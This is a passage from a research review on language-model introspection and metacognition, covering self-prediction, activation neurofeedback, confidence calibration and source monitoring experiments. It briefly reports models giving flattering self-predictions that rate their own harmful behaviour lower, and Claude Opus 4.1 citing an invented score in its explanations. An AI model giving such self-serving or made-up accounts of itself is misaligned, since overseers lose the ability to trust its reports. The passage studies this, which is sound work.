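Two further results fit the sceptic's account. Claude Sonnet 4, given another model's record of past behaviour, predicted that model's behaviour better than the model itself did from the same record (+0.28 against +0.19). The useful information was in the record, which anyone can read. Putting "you" in the question also made the answers more flattering. For harmful behaviours, models given only a description predicted rates 0.15 lower (on a scale from 0 to 1) for themselves than for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar conclude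 that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave and apply it to themselves with a favourable bias.

The frontier models were not clearly better at this. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, their self-reports scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models', with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement remains possible. Their predictions also fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own.

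These findings concern tendencies, meaning how often a model does something across many conversations. A tendency isn't present in the activations at any one moment, so a model may have nothing to monitor when asked about it. When a model has just failed to retrieve an abbot's name, that failure may be present in its activations. *Strangers to Themselves* is therefore strong evidence against trusting a statement like "I would never do that", but much weaker evidence against trusting "I don't know that name".

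### Labels made from a model's own activations

Some researchers have tried to test access to momentary states more directly. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, borrowed a method called neurofeedback, in which people watch a readout of their brain activity and learn to change it. Their version for language models has three steps:

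1. Run the model on a sentence and average one layer's activations over the tokens.
2. Measure how far the average lies along some chosen direction, and label the sentence 1 or 0 accordingly.
3. Show the model many sentences with their labels, and ask it to label a new one.

The sentences described moral and immoral acts. One direction best separated the two kinds, and others were principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, learned to predict the labels. It did best on the moral direction, and better on high-variance components than on low-variance ones. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor only a small part of their activations.

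A label can come from activations and still be easy to guess from the sentence. If a direction in activation space mostly separates kind acts from cruel ones, a model can work out the pattern from the examples and label the next sentence by reading it, without any access to its own activations.

Singh and colleagues checked this in two ways, using Llama 3.1 models. For the moral direction, they randomly shuffled the moral labels before fitting a direction to them. A sentence's position along the resulting arbitrary direction is still a fact about the model's activations, so a model that could read those activations might be expected to learn it. Accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label. For the principal components, they trained simple probes on *input embeddings*, the fixed numbers that represent each token before the model processes it in context. With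 as many training examples as the model had in its prompt, the probes matched or outperformed the model.

A model that fails on an arbitrary direction may still have some access to its activations. Ji-An and colleagues already held that models can report only a few directions, and an arbitrary one could easily fall outside that set. But the embedding probes get the same accuracy as the models without access to those activations, so the models' accuracy is no reason to believe they have it.

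The same problem affects the claim about control. Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to write sentences that would push their activations towards a given label, with some success. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) points out that this experiment did not ensure that the models had privileged access to what they were controlling. A model can notice which sort of sentence goes with a label and write more of the same. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) separates this explanation from two others. The model might use access to its activations to choose sentences, or it might change how it processes a sentence, whoever wrote it. If a different model writes the sentences, the model being tested can't be using access to its activations to choose them.

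Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, chose a state that seems harder to guess. For instance, they told a model that according to an encyclopedia the capital of France is New York, then asked it for the capital. While the model reasoned, they measured how strongly "Paris" and "New York" were present by the share of positions and layers from which they could decode each name. They sorted the results into low, middle and high. Then they gave the model 30 labelled examples and asked it to predict the labels for new questions, without explaining what the labels meant.

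Singh and colleagues trained probes on the same labels. The probes received only the input embeddings of two names from the prompt, such as "France" and "New York". Guessing would give 33% accuracy.

| Predictor | Llama 3 70B, true answer | Llama 3 70B, false answer | Gemma 3 27B, true answer | Gemma 3 27B, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Probe that sees two names | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |

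The probes may be picking up something simple, such as how common a name is. France appears in training text far more often than a small Sicilian town does, so a model will probably have firmer beliefs about France.

This comparison somewhat favors the probes. Singh and colleagues split 900 examples evenly between training and testing, so a probe could learn from 450 examples, while the model's prompt contained only 30. The probes can therefore show that the names contain the information, but not that anyone could extract it from 30 examples.

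Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also have evidence that the probes don't address. They had each model predict labels made from the other's activations, on 356 cases where the two models' internal states differed, and each model was better at predicting its own. A pattern in the input that either model could learn should have helped both about equally. But in all 356 cases Gemma's measured value was above a cutoff and Llama's was below it, so if Gemma merely tended to give higher labels than Llama, each would look better at predicting itself. An input-only baseline on the same cases would help distinguish these explanations.

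They also inserted the false answer into the model's activations while leaving the text alone. The predicted labels moved in the expected direction by 0.52 of a step on average, compared with 0.09 for an unrelated insertion. So the report does depend on what is in the activations. But every output of a language model depends on its activations, and Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues concede that ordinary processing of the inserted content could explain the shift. (Singh and colleagues raise related doubts about tests in which a model has to notice that somebody has altered its activations.)

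### Predicting one's own output

The best evidence for privileged access comes from simpler questions. Binder and colleagues gave a model a prompt, such as the start of a sentence, and asked it to predict the second character of its response without writing out any reasoning. They checked the prediction against the model's response to the same prompt in a separate conversation. They asked about a property of the response because a model asked for the response itself could ignore the hypothetical and simply respond to the prompt.

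Without training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. So Binder and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned a second model on the same number of examples of that behaviour. On new kinds of prompts, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so general ability can't explain the difference. More data didn't close the gap either, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

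A model might still have memorised facts about itself during fine-tuning. To test this, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about itself in the training data. Its self-predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. Stored statements about the old behaviour would have produced the opposite result. Inference from the prompt is also an unlikely explanation, because a rival model trained on thousands of examples should have found most of the patterns that inference could use.

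The advantage is narrow. Models could not predict properties of long responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. GPT-4o correctly predicted whether Llama would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" 76.5% of the time, while Llama itself was right 74.5% of the time. Blandfort and Pawar got similarly narrow gains when they fine-tuned models on the models' own behaviour. They suggest that training can connect a report to a property of one short response because that property is present in the activations that produce the response, whereas a rate across many conversations has no specific location in the model. All of Binder and colleagues' models date from 2024 or earlier.

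Singh and colleagues give the most credit to a 2025 study by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o to choose between options such as condos on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each person gave random weights to the features of the options, and the training data contained the choices but never the weights. When the model later reported the weights, its reports correlated at 0.54 with the weights driving its choices, compared with at most 0.10 for a model without this training. Because the weights were random, the model could not have worked them out from general statements about AI or from a close reading of the question. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that recall could still explain the result, since training may have stored a description of each preference alongside the preference itself, and the model may have looked up that description.

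In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, without fine-tuning them. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, measures what a model knows about its own *policy*, the probabilities with which it picks its outputs. The model has to predict a given word of its response, predict what it will decide about an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length, identify which of several similar questions led to one of its responses, and write clues that help a fresh copy of itself guess a secret word. Models generally predicted themselves better than their peers predicted them (p = 0.021), and Naphade and colleagues conclude that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies.

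Naphade and colleagues use weaker controls than *Looking Inward*. The peers had no training on the model they were predicting, so they may have lost because they knew little about it. There was also no generic question. The word task includes predicting the first word of a response, which a model can do by starting to respond. In the clue game, a copy with the same word associations will guess well whether or not either copy knows anything about itself. Naphade and colleagues also treat their ban on written reasoning as ruling out simulation, but the simulation Binder and colleagues mean happens inside the activations, so the ban does not prevent it.

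The dilemma task is more interesting, because a model is unlikely to simulate pages of reasoning in one step. GPT-5.2's predictions of what it would decide after reasoning were closer to its eventual decisions than its immediate answers were. But the prompt for these predictions mentions careful reasoning, and that alone might lead a model to weigh the dilemma more evenly. An obvious control would be to ask what a careful AI system would conclude, without mentioning the model itself.

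So the sceptic's argument fails for some short, simple outputs, where models do seem to have information about themselves that a well-trained rival lacks. This doesn't show that they monitor anything. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model asked for the second character of its response to "Near the summits of Mount" first computes "Fuji" and then reads off the "u". Singh and colleagues accept that this would be privileged access, but it doesn't require the model to represent its own processing, because the model only has to compute an answer and then a fact about that answer.

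A model asked about an abbot's name can simulate its answer and report the name's second character, even if the name is wrong. To judge whether it knows the name, it also needs some sign of how well retrieval went, such as the probability it gives to that name over others. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked for such a sign in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained classifiers to predict whether a model's answer would be correct, using either that model's activations on the question or another model's. Overall, the model's own activations gave no advantage. They suspected that this was because models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, so they looked only at questions where the models disagreed. On those questions, the model's own activations gave better predictions for factual questions but not for mathematics. The advantage grew from the early-to-middle layers onwards, which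 fits the idea that it comes from retrieving particular memories. These results don't show whether a model can use the same information when asked what it knows, because the predictions came from a separate classifier.

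## What a model knows about the facts in its weights

A model that has learned an abbot's name will usually give it when asked. To know that it knows the name, the model must also, before answering, treat the question differently from similar ones it would get wrong.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) was the first test of whether models know which questions they can answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues trained models to estimate, from the question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly. On trivia, the largest model's estimates had an AUROC of 0.86. The researchers also compared two models trained on different text. Each model's estimates were only about six percentage points higher on questions that it alone could answer than on questions that only the other could, so much of the estimate probably reflected how hard a question is for models in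 general.

### Monkeys that could decline a test

A model can copy the wording of a confidence report from its training text, so some researchers prefer to test how it acts on its uncertainty. They took the idea from research on animals, which can't report their confidence in words.

Robert Hampton published the best-known experiment in 2001. A rhesus monkey saw a picture, waited, and then had to pick it out from several. On some trials the monkey could decline the test and get a less preferred food. According to *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of an Arctic fox, the monkeys remembered less after longer delays and declined tests after long delays, but still did well on the long-delay tests they chose to take. The last result matters most, because a monkey that declined only because the wait was long would do no better on the tests it accepted than on compulsory tests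 after the same wait. Hampton's monkeys seem to have declined when they had forgotten the particular picture.

In a related experiment, Kornell, Son and Terrace had monkeys answer first and then bet by choosing one of two icons. One icon gave a large reward for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, while the other gave a small reward either way. The monkeys chose the risky icon more often after right answers than after errors. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2025) reviews later experiments that confirmed the main finding. Monkeys also tended to decline the test when they had been shown no picture to remember.

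The philosopher Peter Carruthers doubts that any of this requires metacognition. On his account, a monkey with a faint memory has a weak belief about which picture is right. It wants the better food, but its weak belief makes the test a poor bet, so the safe option attracts it more. On this view, uncertainty about the picture, a first-order state, fully explains the choice. The monkey needn't represent its own memory, just as a gambler can turn down bad odds on a horse without thinking about their own mind. Hampton (2019) holds that some of the monkeys' metacognition does appear to rest on introspection of private mental states.

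Both sides agree that something inside the monkey guides its choice and varies with how well it remembers. A sceptic would not grant that language models have even this, but the tests below may be able to show that they do.

### The Delegate Game

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, built two such tests for language models. The tests covered 17 models released between February 2024 and August 2025, so even the newest, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are more than a year behind the current frontier. The tests used 447 graduate-level science problems and 500 questions about obscure facts, each in multiple-choice and short-answer versions.

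The first test, the Delegate Game, goes like this:

1. The model answers every question on its own, which establishes what it gets right.
2. A new prompt shows it 50 other questions from the same set. It sees its own answers to these without marks, and whether a teammate got each one right.
3. The model then gets a question from step 1 and either answers it or passes it to the teammate. The aim is to maximise the team's right answers.
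4. Ackerman compares the questions it passed on with the ones it got wrong in step 1.

A model could do fairly well here by passing on questions that look hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for the topic, the type of answer, the length of the question and similar features, and, where possible, for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. A partial correlation measures the remaining link between a model's decisions and its earlier marks, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one.

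Many models had correlations reliably above zero, but the highest for any model on any question set was about 0.3, and few were above zero on all four sets. Newer models generally did better. Results showed no clear difference between facts and science problems, although people seem to find it easier to tell at a glance whether they know a fact.

Ackerman also used a second yardstick, the *entropy* of the model's answer probabilities in step 1. Entropy is low when nearly all the probability is on one option and high when it is spread out. Correlations with entropy reached almost 0.5. This is a fairer measure of whether a model uses the signal it has, because the first measure penalises a model for keeping a question on which it was certain and wrong. (Only some of the models return probabilities, so the two maximums aren't strictly comparable.)

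Asking the models for a decision produced different information from asking them for a report. Ackerman also asked them directly how confident they were that they would answer each question correctly. In most cases, this stated confidence followed the surface features more closely than the models' decisions did, and followed entropy less closely.

The models still used their uncertainty badly. A team whose member delegates well should beat both members working alone, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed this, by 5.4 percentage points on multiple-choice science and 8.6 on short-answer facts. Ackerman gives several reasons:

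- Some models hardly ever delegated. OpenAI's were nearly always biased towards answering, GPT-5 most of all.
- Answers were unstable. When models chose to answer, they gave a different answer from the one in step 1 almost 30% of the time.
- Models followed misleading cues. Several passed on questions that asked for a number, although they were better than average at those.

Claude Opus 4.1 did poorly in another way. When the prompt let it explain its choices, it sometimes cited its score on the first 50 questions, which it had no way of knowing. It gave the score as 22% in one explanation, when it delegated, and as 64% in another, when it answered. The explanations seem to have followed from the decisions, or at least not to have come from a stable estimate.

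Ackerman concedes that the controls may have missed some surface cues, and that developers may have trained models to recognise the kinds of question they are bad at. Another worry, similar to Carruthers's, is that the token for "delegate" competes with the tokens for the possible answers. If a model's probability is spread over four answers, "delegate" can be the most likely token just because no single answer has a high probability. To test this, Ackerman had some of the better models output only a decision to answer or delegate, and showed them the question again if they chose to answer. Their decisions still followed their earlier uncertainty, though less closely, so competition between tokens may explain part of the result but probably not all of it.

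### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can tell which answer it would give. The model sees a question from step 1 again, without its earlier answer. The prompt says, truthfully or not, that the earlier answer was wrong and that the model must choose a different one. To avoid repeating that answer, the model has to work out what it was.

Models also change answers for no good reason, so Ackerman ran a neutral version in which the prompt merely says that the first response was lost in transmission. The score is how far the change rate rises, as a share of how far it could have risen:

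lift = (change rate in the game − neutral change rate) / (1 − neutral change rate)

If a model changes 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 60% after being told it was wrong, its lift is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The best models had a lift of about 0.5.

A model could raise its change rate without knowing its first answer by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or making its choices noisier, so Ackerman checked for each strategy. Random choice would give chance accuracy on questions the model had really got wrong, but accuracy was higher than that. A model that picked implausible options would avoid the option that had been its second favourite in step 1. Noise would raise the entropy of its answers. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1 were the only models whose changes fitted none of these strategies on either multiple-choice set. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim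 report on the experiment, found that when GPT-4.1 changed its answer to a factual question, it moved to its former second choice 71% of the time, against 33% by chance, and the entropy of its answers fell.

All the models Ackerman could check were more likely to change answers they had been *unsure* of. This doesn't fit with a model that looks up its first answer and avoids it, which should find it easiest to change the answers it had been surest of. The instruction seems to have lowered the probability of the leading answer, which was enough to change the answer only when the lead was small. That would still depend on which answer was leading, so it is a kind of self-knowledge, but cruder than remembering or rehearsing an answer.

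Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well in the first game, which tested delegating, while OpenAI's models did best in the second, which tested changing their answers. Having information about one's own answers and using it for a new purpose also seem to be separate abilities. When Grok 3 delegated a question, it sometimes added what it would have answered, often correctly, yet in the short-answer version of the second game it avoided those answers no more than chance would predict.

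### Keeping, withdrawing and betting

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* is a more recent test of whether monitoring leads to control. Cacioli gave 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from early 2026, 524 items on subjects ranging from factual claims to invented words. After most answers, the model had to say whether it would keep or withdraw the answer and whether it would bet on it. The main score is the *withdraw delta*:

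withdraw delta = P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right)

System B from earlier would score 0.70 − 0.14 = 0.56 if it withdrew the answers it marked "not sure". A model that keeps all its answers scores 0, and so does one that withdraws them all.

Five models, four of them versions of Gemini, kept at least 95% of their answers, whether right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90%, although nearly all its answers were right. Eight models withdrew wrong answers at least 15 percentage points more often than right ones on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at 39 points. The remaining six fell in between. These groups are rough, since moving the cutoffs by five points would reclassify about half the models.

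Cacioli says the models that kept everything may monitor their errors without using that information to control their choices. But a model with no information about its errors could also keep everything, so we can't distinguish the two cases from the choices alone.

The individual scores also need care, because Cacioli gave each item only once and strong models make few mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6's most striking result, a delta of 93 points, came from 88 items that mostly involved comparing numbers. The model got 97.7% of them right, so that delta depends on two wrong answers.

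Across all the models, the correlation between accuracy and withdraw delta was +0.16, which suggests little relationship in either direction. This doesn't fit well with Cacioli's second claim, that the most accurate models tend to be the worst at monitoring. Some models do match the claim, such as GLM-5, which came first on accuracy and ninth on withdraw delta, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which came thirteenth on accuracy and second on withdraw delta. Cacioli also cites the earlier study of four small models as support, but the reversal there depended on faulty marking.

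On 72 further items, the models had to choose whether to answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered directly 98.6% of the time, which Cacioli interprets as monitoring without adjusting their strategy. But under these rules a model should answer directly whenever its chance of being right is above one half, and Sonnet scored 0.91 by doing so. Haiku, which asked for hints on 14% of the items, scored 0.80. A model that is usually right gains little from caution here, so the test doesn't show that Sonnet lacked it.

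There was no general trend with model size. On the 90 items designed to test calibration, larger models had higher deltas in the GPT-5.4 family and lower ones in the Qwen family, and size made little difference among Gemma models. Scores also varied by subject within most models, so a single score for a model's self-knowledge hides these differences. *Domain-level metacognitive monitoring in frontier LLMs* (2026) compares 33 models on 1,500 exam questions and reports a similar result for stated confidence. Confidence separated right from wrong answers best on applied and professional subjects, with an average AUROC of 0.74, and worst on formal reasoning and natural science.

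### Telling a model where it is weak

If a model fails because it lacks information about itself, giving it that information should help. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested this with 16 models, mostly open ones from 2024 and 2025. Wang first gave each model questions in eight domains, such as arithmetic, factual knowledge and social reasoning, and called a domain weak if the model's accuracy was below its own median. The models then worked on 597 tasks, each with two parts from different domains, and could answer, use a tool or defer. Wang counted a confident failure when a model handled a part from a weak domain on its own and got it wrong.

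| Condition | Confident failures, average of 16 models |
|---|---|
| No information about itself | 60.0% |
| The model sees its own scores by domain | 60.5% |
| It sees the scores and an instruction to act on them | 51.4% |
| An outside program enforces limits based on the scores | 14.3% |

In the second row, the models had a fair summary of their weaknesses in the prompt but were no more careful than before. An explicit instruction helped somewhat. This is good evidence that giving a model information about itself doesn't automatically change its behavior, at least for models of that age.

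The last row is less impressive than it looks because deferring never counts as a failure, so a program that deferred everything would score 0%. Wang reports that 39% of the program's deferrals were unnecessary, and that overall success rises from 37% to 48% if whoever receives the deferred work is right half the time. That gain is worthwhile but far smaller than the fall in confident failures.

Wang concludes that the models know their weaknesses but fail to act on them. The evidence that they know their weaknesses is thin. Wang mainly measures self-knowledge by the difference between a model's accuracy when it has to bet points on its answer and its accuracy when it simply answers. Both accuracies measure the model's performance, not its judgment of itself.

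In another of Wang's comparisons, a program deferred the tasks on which the model's own confidence was lowest, instead of choosing them by domain. Deferring 48% of tasks this way cut confident failures by 50%, about what deferring 48% at random would achieve. So the models' confidence on these tasks seems to have contained very little information about which answers were wrong, which suggests a problem with monitoring in addition to any they may have had with control.

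### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what a model learns when it gets better at metacognition. They tested ten small open models, from Llama 2 (2023) to Qwen3.5 (2026), on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so Yax and colleagues could define a model's accuracy on each question exactly, as the probability it gave to the correct option.

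Before training, each model was asked for its percentage chance of answering a given question correctly. These estimates had almost no correlation with actual accuracy (0.04). Each model was then trained to predict its accuracy, with a probe reading the prediction from its final activations. On topics left out of the training, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, the correlation rose to 0.73 on average. Some of that rise may come from using a probe instead of a written percentage, since an untrained model's activations could contain information that its written percentage doesn't reflect.

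A correlation of 0.73 sounds as if the models had learned to tell when they are right. To see what else they might have learned, Yax and colleagues also measured *output consistency*, which is how strongly a model favours one option, whichever it is:

consistency = 1 − H(p) / log M

H(p) is the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, of the probabilities p that the model assigns to the M options. If all the options are equally probable, entropy is log M, so consistency is 0. If one option has all the probability, entropy is 0 and consistency is 1.

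Suppose the question is which of four men was abbot in 840, and the answer is B:

| | A | B (right) | C | D | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Has no idea | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Reliably picks the wrong man | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

For the last row, H(p) = −(0.97 log 0.97 + 3 × 0.01 log 0.01) = 0.168 with natural logarithms. Dividing by log 4 = 1.386 gives 0.12, so consistency is 0.88, the same as in the first row, because the formula does not depend on which option is right. A model whose confidence predicts accuracy should be very confident in the first row and have almost no confidence in the third, while a model whose confidence only tracks its consistency would be equally confident in both.

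On science and medicine, the trained models' confidence tracked their consistency more closely than their accuracy. After training on medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B gave confidences that correlated at 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy on new medical topics. It was highly confident on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong answer, and its confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a blind guess, although its accuracy often did. The correlation with accuracy was still high because a reasonably competent model is usually right when it is consistent.

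On arithmetic, by contrast, Qwen's confidence followed accuracy (a correlation of 0.99) more closely than consistency (0.84). But the test questions were easy multiplications, which were close to the easy additions and harder multiplications in the training data. When Yax and colleagues gave the arithmetic-trained models questions on science or medicine, the models' confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across all the test questions, the further a question was from the training questions, the more confidence resembled consistency. Confidence also came to follow consistency early in training, and followed accuracy only later, on questions close to the training data.

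Yax and colleagues compare the two signals, consistency and accuracy, to a first-person and a third-person view. The model has to read something from its own state to track consistency, but it tracks accuracy by learning how often it has been right on particular kinds of question, which anyone with the marked answers could also learn. The accuracy signal could catch a reliably wrong answer, which the consistency signal could not, but it needs no access to the model's own state and doesn't extend to unfamiliar subjects.

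The earlier tests hint at the same thing. In the Delegate Game, models' decisions seemed to follow their entropy more closely than their correctness. In Cacioli's battery, 17 of the 20 models got all six trick questions about invented words wrong, and kept and bet on every one of those answers. Park and colleagues trained models to say whether they knew an answer but didn't separate accuracy from consistency, so their models' "Yes" might also have come to mean something closer to "I would say the same thing again".

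### Whether following consistency is self-monitoring

There is a good case for testing a model's confidence against its self-consistency rather than its accuracy, since how strongly a model favours one answer is a state of the model. Whether a particular man was abbot of a monastery in 840 depends on what happened there, and inspecting the weights or activations could not settle it. If the training text contained a mistake, a model can hold the false belief as firmly as a true one, and even a perfect monitor of its internal state would then report high confidence. Yax and colleagues make this argument and also point to evidence from humans. In 2021 Caziot and Mamassian found that human confidence in perceptual judgments reflects self-consistency more closely than accuracy, although they defined consistency a little differently, as the probability of giving the same answer again.

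However, the experiment leaves some doubt about whether the models were assessing themselves. Training changed each model so much that it could no longer answer the questions, so a modified copy was predicting the original's accuracy. The copy could be using its inherited knowledge to work out how consistent the original would be, or it could have learned which kinds of question models answer inconsistently. When Yax and colleagues moved the probe to the middle of the network, confidence still followed consistency, so the probe probably wasn't just copying the final answer probabilities. But they didn't test whether one model could predict another's consistency equally well, and without that test there is no evidence of privileged access. The test would be fairly easy to run, since all ten models were given the same questions.

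Carruthers's objection applies here as well. For a model, being certain about the abbot just means assigning a high probability, such as 0.97, to one abbot, so a model could hesitate when its probabilities are spread out without representing them as spread out. In this experiment, turning that certainty into a statement about the model took a probe and many thousands of training examples. I think the trained system monitors certainty, and the untrained models' near-zero correlation gives little reason to think they were reporting it before.

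For someone relying on the answer, the difference matters most when the model is consistently wrong. Confidence that follows consistency helps catch guesses, because a model with no information about the abbot will spread its probability over several names. But that confidence stays high when the model always picks the same wrong name, and asking five times won't reveal the error because the answers will agree. Catching it requires a source outside the weights, such as a copy of the monastery's chronicle placed in the conversation.

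## What a model knows about the conversation it is in

Suppose the user does paste in the chronicle, but only after the model has guessed the abbot's name. The conversation now contains two names for the abbot in 840, one from the chronicle and one that the model made up. If the user asks again forty messages later, the model has to tell which name came from the chronicle. It would also help if the model could predict whether it will find the right name again, so that it could save a note if it expected to fail.

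### Telling one's own words from somebody else's

*Reality monitoring* is the ability to distinguish what one produced from what one was given. The psychologists Johnson and Raye proposed in 1981 that people do this using the qualities of the memory. Memories of words they saw tend to contain more perceptual detail, while memories of words they imagined contain more trace of the thinking that produced them. People often misremember an imagined word as one they saw.

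Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted a task used with people. They gave models pairs of related words. Half of the pairs showed both words, and the model copied the second one. In the other half, the second word was blank, and the model filled it in with a word of its own. The model then rated how related the two words were, judged whether the second word was "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own), and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

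The six models were four versions of Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion weights, plus Llama 3.3 70B and a version of Llama 4. All of them date from between December 2024 and April 2025, so they are well behind the current frontier. Ranjan and colleagues arranged the conversation in three ways:

- *Single-Turn*: the model did all four steps in one reply.
- *Trial-Chain*: the model did the four steps in four successive messages.
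- *Episodic-Chain*: the model first worked through 10 or 20 pairs. Only then did it get questions about the source of each second word, and each question showed only the first word of the pair.

In the first two arrangements, all six models identified every one of their own words. This did not require self-knowledge, because the prompt for such a pair had a row of underscores where the second word should have been, and a model only had to detect the blank to answer "internal". Ranjan and colleagues also attribute the perfect score to retrieval, since the word was still in view.

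The score also covers only half of the task, because a model that called every word "internal" would get 100% on its own words too. The models differed widely on the supplied words. Gemma 3 12B correctly identified only 47.9% of them in the Trial-Chain, roughly chance, while Llama 3.3 identified 94.4% in the Single-Turn arrangement and all of them in the Trial-Chain.

Many of the errors on supplied words began with bad copying. In the Single-Turn arrangement, Gemma 3 12B wrote something other than the supplied word 63% of the time, and these copying errors were the strongest predictor of a wrong source judgment. But it isn't clear that those judgments were wrong. If the prompt supplied "bed" and the model wrote "dream", then "internal" is a fair description of where "dream" came from. Bad copying also doesn't explain all the errors. When Gemma copied correctly, it got every source right in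 the Single-Turn arrangement but only 53.5% right in the Trial-Chain.

### After a delay

The Episodic-Chain is a better test. Given the first word of a pair, the model has to find that pair among many and then work out how the second word got there. Models also make mistakes on it, so their confidence can be compared with their accuracy.

| Delayed test, average of six models | Supplied words | Own words | Both |
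|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |
| All conversations | 66.4% | 47.6% | 57.0% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Ranjan and colleagues describe the result as an advantage for supplied words and connect it with Johnson and Raye's theory, in which perceptual detail helps people recognise what they were given. But most of the advantage looks like response bias. Without feedback, the models called 76% of supplied words "external", but also 62% of their own, so they mostly answered "external" for both. Sensitivity (d′) was close to 0 for most models. One version of Gemma 3 27B got all of its own words wrong in 376 of 400 conversations. Llama 3.3 was the exception, with a d′ of 2.0 for 10 pairs and 1.6 for 20.

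Confidence did not predict which judgments were right. In conversations with both right and wrong judgments, the models were on average 0.001 points more confident in the right ones, on the six-point scale. Confidence depended mostly on which model made the judgment. Each conversation tested only five or ten words of each kind, and models often got all of them right or all of them wrong, so in more than half of the cases Ranjan and colleagues could not compute gamma.

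"Delay" also means something different for a model. A person's memory of a word fades, but the earlier messages, including the blanks, stayed in the conversation throughout the test. A model could in principle have found the right pair and looked for the underscores. So the delayed test still measures retrieval from visible text, but the retrieval is harder, and most of these models were bad at it. One possible explanation is that Ranjan and colleagues left the limit on input length at the software's default. If a conversation ran over the limit, the oldest pairs would have dropped out of view. Llama 3.3's scores suggest that this didn't happen, at least for that model.

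### What feedback changed

In half of the delayed conversations, each new message began with a verdict on the model's previous response. As the table shows, this feedback removed the average bias towards "external" but barely changed overall accuracy. Individual models changed in opposite directions, though. With 10 pairs, Llama 3.3's d′ rose from 2.01 to 2.28, while Gemma 3 12B's fell to −0.95.

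A d′ clearly below 0 means that Gemma's answers carried information but with the labels swapped, so that it tended to call its own words supplied and supplied words its own. Part of this could be explained by the model repeating the last answer announced in the feedback. With five words of each kind in random order, only four of the other nine match the last one, so a model that did this would be right a little less than half the time. That gives a d′ of only about −0.3, so something else must have contributed too.

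Llama 3.3's judgments improved, but the AUROC of its confidence fell to 0.34, so a wrong judgment usually came with more confidence than a right one. Ranjan and colleagues warn that a model can become more accurate while its confidence becomes misleading. But among the supplied words alone, Llama's confidence became more informative with feedback. Both results are possible if the model is less confident about the kind of word it judges better.

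During the first phase, before any question about sources, the feedback also included statements such as "Last trial was a perceived trial type". The conversation therefore contained the source of each word in plain English, but the models still averaged 57%. This is good evidence that they were not using the record well. It also makes the comparison a poor test of whether feedback can teach reality monitoring, because the feedback condition gave the models more information about the sources.

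### When the transcript labels its speakers

An ordinary conversation is easier still, because the harness labels every message with its speaker. A sceptic can therefore argue that a model that knows who said what has only read the labels, which anyone with the transcript could do.

Models do not always use a message's label to tell who wrote it. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the same text into a message labelled as the model's own, the user's, or the system's (the developer's instructions), and asked the model who had written it. Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model, gave the answer "you" a probability of 0.77 when the label was its own and at most 0.07 otherwise. But only 7 of the 25 open models they tested could recognise messages under their own label.

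In 13 of the models, including all seven successful ones, the activations for the text differed distinctly when it had the model's own label. Li and colleagues then edited the activations of six of the seven to remove this difference, without changing the text. The models almost stopped claiming the messages as their own, but still answered at least 93% of questions about the content correctly. In a guessing game where the right move depended on who had written a message, the same edits changed how some models played, although nobody had asked them about authorship.

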